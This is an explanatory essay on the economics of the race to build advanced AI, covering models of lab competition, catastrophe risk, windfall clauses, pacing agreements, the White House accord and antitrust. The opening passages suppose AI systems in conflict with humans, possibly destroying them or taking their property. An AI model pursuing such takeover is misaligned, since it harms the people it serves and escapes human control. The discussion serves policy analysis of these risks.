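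Salib and Goldstein rely on many small exchanges to keep the peace, such as computing time in return for a cancer drug, rather than on a treaty, which nobody would be left to enforce if one side destroyed the other. If the expected value of future trade is 10 to each side, peace is worth 13, and neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. Attacking is still the best reply to an attack, so trade turns the conflict into a trust dilemma but doesn't guarantee peace. They argue that a right not to be switched off would do less, because it only takes something from one side and gives it to the other.

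People would need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein point to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than any typist still hires one, because an hour of surgery is worth more than an hour of typing. But the principle doesn't guarantee a wage people can live on. If running another copy of an AI typist costs ten cents an hour, nobody will pay a human typist much more than that for the same work.

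Mowshowitz thinks that AI systems with property rights would eventually own nearly all capital. Trammell and Patel's reasoning about savers supports this. Suppose AI systems start with 1% of the world's capital, all capital earns 20% a year, and AI systems reinvest all their returns while people reinvest half of theirs. AI systems would then own most of the capital after about 53 years. Mowshowitz adds that AI systems might eventually take the rest from people while respecting each other's property. Taxes could slow the shift in ownership, but only while people controlled the government. Salib and Goldstein's proposal might therefore keep the peace for some time but still leave human owners with a shrinking share of capital.

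### Who gains from an earlier date

A tax on the winner's prize would weaken the motive to race in the same way as the cap OpenAI once put on its investors' returns, and more predictably than the threat of seizure. It would also raise money for the public.

The table assumes that AI causes no catastrophe and eventually replaces most paid work. "Other capital owners" are people with substantial investments outside the labs, and "workers" are people who live mainly on wages in countries with labs. "Secure" means that owners keep nearly all they have, and "insecure" means that whoever holds power can take it.

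| | Secure rights | Taxed or shared | Insecure rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab shareholders | Gain most if their lab wins, but lose if the extra speed helps a rival win | Gain less, and may gain even if another lab wins | Gain only if those in power honour their shares |
| Other capital owners | Gain from higher returns, though older businesses may lose value | Gain if the higher returns exceed the tax | Risk losing their property sooner |
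| Workers | Gain from cheaper goods, but lose wages and years of saving | Gain if payments start before wages fall | Lose bargaining power sooner and depend on whoever is in charge |
| People in countries without labs | Gain from cheaper goods, but poor countries lose their main way of catching up | Gain most if they own shares or receive part of the tax | Depend on foreign rulers they can't vote out |

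## How much of the speed comes from the contest, and what would slow it

Labs would hurry somewhat even without rivals, because profits this year are worth more than the same profits in five years. Gan tries to separate this effect from the extra speed that competition adds. Gan models three labs through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can do the engineering work of AI research and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

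### What a month of waiting costs a lab

Suppose each of three labs will be worth 100 at the end of the takeoff period, and the winner will get another 300. A catastrophe at any of them would leave them all with nothing. If the labs are evenly matched, each has a one-in-three chance of winning, so each expects 200 if there is no catastrophe.

A lab that takes a month longer than its rivals loses money in two ways. It gets its money a month later, which at 3% interest a year costs it 0.25% of its expected payoff of 200, or 0.5. Its chance of winning also drops from 33.3% to about 31.7%, which costs it another 5. These odds come from Gan's baseline, where a one-year lead over two level rivals raises a lab's chance of winning to 55%. In total, the month costs the lab 5.5, or 2.75% of its expected payoff.

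In return, safety researchers get an extra month. Let $V$ be the reduction in cumulative hazard, the total danger over the takeoff period, if all three labs took a month longer. Each lab creates a third of the danger, so a lab that waits alone reduces the hazard by only $V/3$. It will wait only if $V$ is at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

With $N$ labs and a monthly interest rate of $r$, a lab accepts another month of delay only if

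$$V \ge Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Here $\kappa$ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, which is 300 out of 600 in the example. The first term, $Nr$, is the sum of ordinary impatience, $r$, and the hazard externality, $(N-1)r$, and the second term is the contest. With three labs, $r$ at 0.25%, $\kappa$ at 0.075 and $\pi$ at 0.5, impatience contributes 0.25%, the externality 0.5% and the contest 7.5%.

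A rule that delayed all three labs by a month would leave their odds of winning unchanged and reduce the danger by the full $V$. The labs would jointly accept it if $V$ were at least 0.25%.

An extra month is worth more when the labs are moving fast, so they slow down only until $V$ has fallen to the level they require. The table shows where they stop slowing down in Gan's baseline.

| | Hazard cut that justifies a month's delay | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
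|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab bears all the danger it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The chance of catastrophe is 69 percentage points higher when labs race than when they follow a common rule. Removing the contest first lowers it by 63 points, or 91% of the gap. If each lab already bears all the danger it adds, removing the contest lowers it by only another 27 points, or 39%. The order matters because the contest and each lab's neglect of the danger it creates multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of that danger will accept three times as much of it for the same improvement in its odds of winning. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

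### How far to trust the 65%

The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured either. Gan then chose $\kappa$ so that racing labs would spend half their computing on capability research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to make labs race this hard despite so much danger, but it can't show that they do.

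If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the gap shrinks from 69 points to 21, and the contest explains 44% of it on average. Below about 12%, impatience and the hazard externality are enough to make labs go at full speed, so the contest explains none of the gap. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, though those figures aren't specifically about a full-speed takeoff.

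The interest rate matters too. Gan uses 3% a year, which is low for investors in a risky industry. At 10%, $Nr$ would be about 2.5% a month. In the 25% case, the last month of delay is worth only 1.7%, so labs would go at full speed even if they gained nothing by arriving first. In the 75% case, most of the 8.3% would still have to come from the contest.

The 69-month takeoff also depends on computing power continuing to double every six months. Labs can finish while spending just 0.06% on capability research because they end up with nearly 3,000 times as much computing power as they started with. Labs whose models barely improved for years might struggle to pay for that. The direction of Gan's result is more believable than its size, because a lab that could lose customers to a rival has more reason to hurry than the labs do as a group, but the 65% figure comes from only one scenario.

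### What each remedy changes

The formula helps to compare remedies because each one acts on a different part of it. The table uses Gan's baseline. The tax is an interpretation of one of Gan's tests, in which the winner's extra 300 falls to 100.

| Remedy | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows to the common rule's pace | 20 months for its rivals | 57% |
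| Every lab spends 25% on safety instead of 5% | 16 months | 54% |
| Two labs instead of three | 28 months | 53% |
| A two-thirds tax on the winner's prize | 29 months | 49% |
| A common rule that adds at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no time limit | 69 months | 6% |
| Full sharing of findings | 69 months | 6% |

If only one lab chooses to slow down, the benefit comes mostly from removing that lab's own third of the danger. If its rivals carried on as before, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 61%. But they would also slow down a little, from 50% of their computing to 35%, which would lower the chance to 57%. The lab that chose to slow down would arrive about four years after them, with roughly a 1% chance of winning, so it is hard to see why its investors would agree.

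Under full sharing, every lab publishes each capability finding at once, so no lab can get ahead and the contest disappears. Each lab's research also advances its rivals' models, so when one lab slows down, all three models arrive a little later and become a little safer. Each lab then has the same incentive as under a common rule, without anyone setting a speed limit. Releasing an open-weight model months after building it has a much weaker effect, because the lab keeps its lead for those months. In practice, labs could keep their best research private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published. Labs in Gan's model spend nothing on research beyond the computing they use. Real labs spend heavily on it, and if they had to give away every result, they might do too little research even when there was no danger.

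Having fewer labs weakens the contest because each has fewer rivals to take the prize from. With four labs instead of three, the chance of catastrophe rises to 81%. This figure assumes that the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, a fourth lab can make the others slow down, although the total danger still rises in Gan's calculations. Mergers would also let the remaining labs charge users more.

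A tax slows the race only if it falls more heavily on the winner's prize than on the labs' other profits. A tax that took the same share of all profits would reduce what a lab loses by arriving late and what it loses in a catastrophe by the same proportion, so the lab would make the same choice.

### Promising to give the prize away

A windfall clause is a firm's promise to donate a large part of any enormous profits it earns from AI. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to share wealth. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams cut safety to win, and found that it could also make a race safer.

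When everyone knows everyone's skill, the leader's safety level in that model is its lead in skill divided by $e$, which measures how bad it is to lose to a safe rival (at 1, losing is as bad as a disaster). If the leader is 0.2 ahead and $e$ is 0.5, its safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

Now suppose the winner must donate a share $\tau$ of its profits, and firms think seeing profits go to good causes is $w$ times as bad as a disaster. The race then proceeds as if $e$ had fallen to

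$$e \cdot \frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau w}$$

If the winner donates half and $w$ is 0.2, $e$ falls from 0.5 to 0.28. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.72, and the chance of disaster drops to 28%. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65 despite the donation, because the leader is much more likely to survive. The loser's expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.47. If the winner had to donate about 65%, the leader would choose full safety.

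Bova and colleagues found that firms gain more from signing the clause when the race is more dangerous. They suggest that it take effect only once every firm has signed, so that no firm is bound alone. They also found that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead.

Collecting the money is harder. Every firm has a reason to sign before the race, but the winner has little reason to pay afterwards, and it might be powerful enough to ignore a court. Bova and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The promise also works only on people who race for money. A founder who wants to decide how the technology develops would still want to win, even if they had to give the profits away.

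### When labs can respond to each other

The labs in Gan's model choose their research shares once and can't react to one another, so any voluntary pledge to slow down fails. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time, including to stop and restart, unlike the firms in their earlier *Racing to Ruin*. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is danger only while the leading firm is ahead of that research. Firms can race at full speed or "pace", which means advancing no faster than safety research does.

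Suppose a firm at full speed raises its own profits at a rate of 40% a year and lowers its rival's at 30%, while safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each gains an extra 5% a year, which is half the difference between 40% and 30%. If the rival races regardless, the leader gains an extra 20% a year by racing too, which is half of 40%. Whether each firm races depends on how these gains compare with the hazard it faces when it gets ahead of safety.

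| Yearly hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Only racing |
| 5% to 20% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 20% | Pacing, but not constant racing |

In general, the two limits are $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, where $g$ is the speed of safety research as a fraction of a racing firm's speed, $\alpha$ is the gain from a firm's own progress and $\beta$ is the harm from its rival's. Faster safety research lowers both limits. If safety research advanced at 80% of a racing firm's speed, the limits would be 2% and 8%. When the danger grows with the distance from safety, patient firms are more likely to pace, because they care more about the high danger late in a race.

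Between the limits, both firms prefer pacing, but each needs to believe the other will pace too. They can sustain the arrangement by threatening to race forever if either breaks it. Voluntary restraint can therefore last when the danger is moderate, but not when it is small.

The threat works only if a firm notices that its rival has sped up. Labs use new models internally before releasing them, and in this example, a firm that races unseen for a year gains a half-year lead that it keeps. With an interest rate of 12%, pacing can be sustained if detection takes up to 11 months when the hazard is 6% a year, or up to about four and a half years when it is 10%. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that firms must watch each other much more closely when the hazard is near the lower limit. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the labs and report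 on unreleased models.

### The White House accord

Voluntary restraint became a serious topic in September 2026, when Amodei called for labs to "pace the frontier". Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, does much less than that. It calls for four layers of oversight at each company: internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

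Gan argues that the accord wouldn't slow the race even if it were law, because labs could still choose their speed. It could reduce the danger by making them do more safety research. But if every lab raised the share of its computing used for safety from 5% to 25%, safer models would also make speed less risky, and labs would raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Under a common rule with the same share for safety, it would be 4%.

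The audits might do more good if they showed each lab how advanced its rivals' unreleased models were, since that would shorten the delay in detecting a race. But the accord doesn't require anyone to publish their results.

### Limits on capability

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that labs keep building smarter AI but limit how far superintelligence exceeds human ability. Labs would agree on the limits and show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The education technologist Stephen Downes thinks that such movable limits amount to none (Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). That is too dismissive if labs can be found to fall short, but so far nobody has defined adequate safeguards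 or chosen who will judge them.

A limit on capability works differently from a limit on speed. If every lab must stop at the same level of capability until all may continue, a lab that gets there three months early gains only three months of better sales, and its rivals catch up while it waits. If each lab may continue once its own safeguards pass a test, the labs will compete to pass first. That contest could be useful if the test is hard to cheat, because the winner would be the lab that made its models safe soonest.

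OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A perplexity of eight means the model is as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record on this measure. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him admitting that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". That openness makes pacing easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model, though it may also tempt a lab with a close rival to cut back on safety.

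Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's figures and an offer to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. He considers perplexity an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Perplexity doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A lab at the limit could therefore keep advancing by putting its computing into that stage, and the contest would, in Gan's terms, continue in whatever the rule didn't measure.

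Pachocki suggested that each lab could adopt the common limits on its own. If only some did, the limits would be more like one lab's restraint than a common rule. The same problem arises between countries. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so an American rule that added 12 months to development could erase that lead unless China also agreed to slow down or a chip shortage held it back.

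### Antitrust and the cost to users

An agreement between labs to slow down is also an agreement between competitors to delay better products. Such agreements are rightly suspect under competition law, because competitors can benefit from a delay that harms users. Labs A and B, for example, would both have liked to wait a year, but their users would have gotten better products later.

American law leaves some room for cooperation. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that places qualifying joint research and standard-setting under the "rule of reason", so courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition instead of banning it outright. Gan would separate agreements on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. The two kinds overlap, since a slower pace of research changes what labs can sell. Gan adds that even the accord's regular meetings on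 safety standards may raise antitrust concerns, although the accord doesn't limit speed.

If the government set the rule, labs wouldn't need to make a private deal. But critics of pacing warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms' profits. A rule that slows every lab equally preserves their order, so the leaders have a selfish reason to support it whether or not the danger is real.

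A slower race would have some benefit for users. Under Gan's common rule, customers' share of computing would rise from 45% to about 95%, so labs could do about twice as much work for them with their existing models. Gan's model has no prices, so it can't show whether users would be better off overall in the meantime.

The larger drawback of slowing down is that the finished technology arrives 51 months later. If it would have prevented every death, about 260 million people, or roughly 3% of everyone alive, would die during the delay. In Gan's baseline, slowing down also lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, that is a good trade even for people alive today, though it would be a bad one if racing carried only a 3% risk to begin with.

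Gan's common rule isn't necessarily too slow for society, even though it leaves out users' gains, because a catastrophe would destroy those gains too. If users also discount the future at 3% a year, a month's delay reduces their gains by 0.25%, plus about 0.06% for the people who die that month. In a catastrophe, users would lose all of those gains, along with what they already have. On those assumptions, society should accept a month's delay if it cuts the hazard by about 0.3%, which is much closer to the common rule's 0.25% than to the racing labs' 8.3%.

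A shorter delay is easier to defend if the danger is uncertain. Limiting the common rule to a delay of 12 extra months would lower the chance of catastrophe in Gan's baseline from 75% to 47%, and at most about 62 million people would die during the delay.
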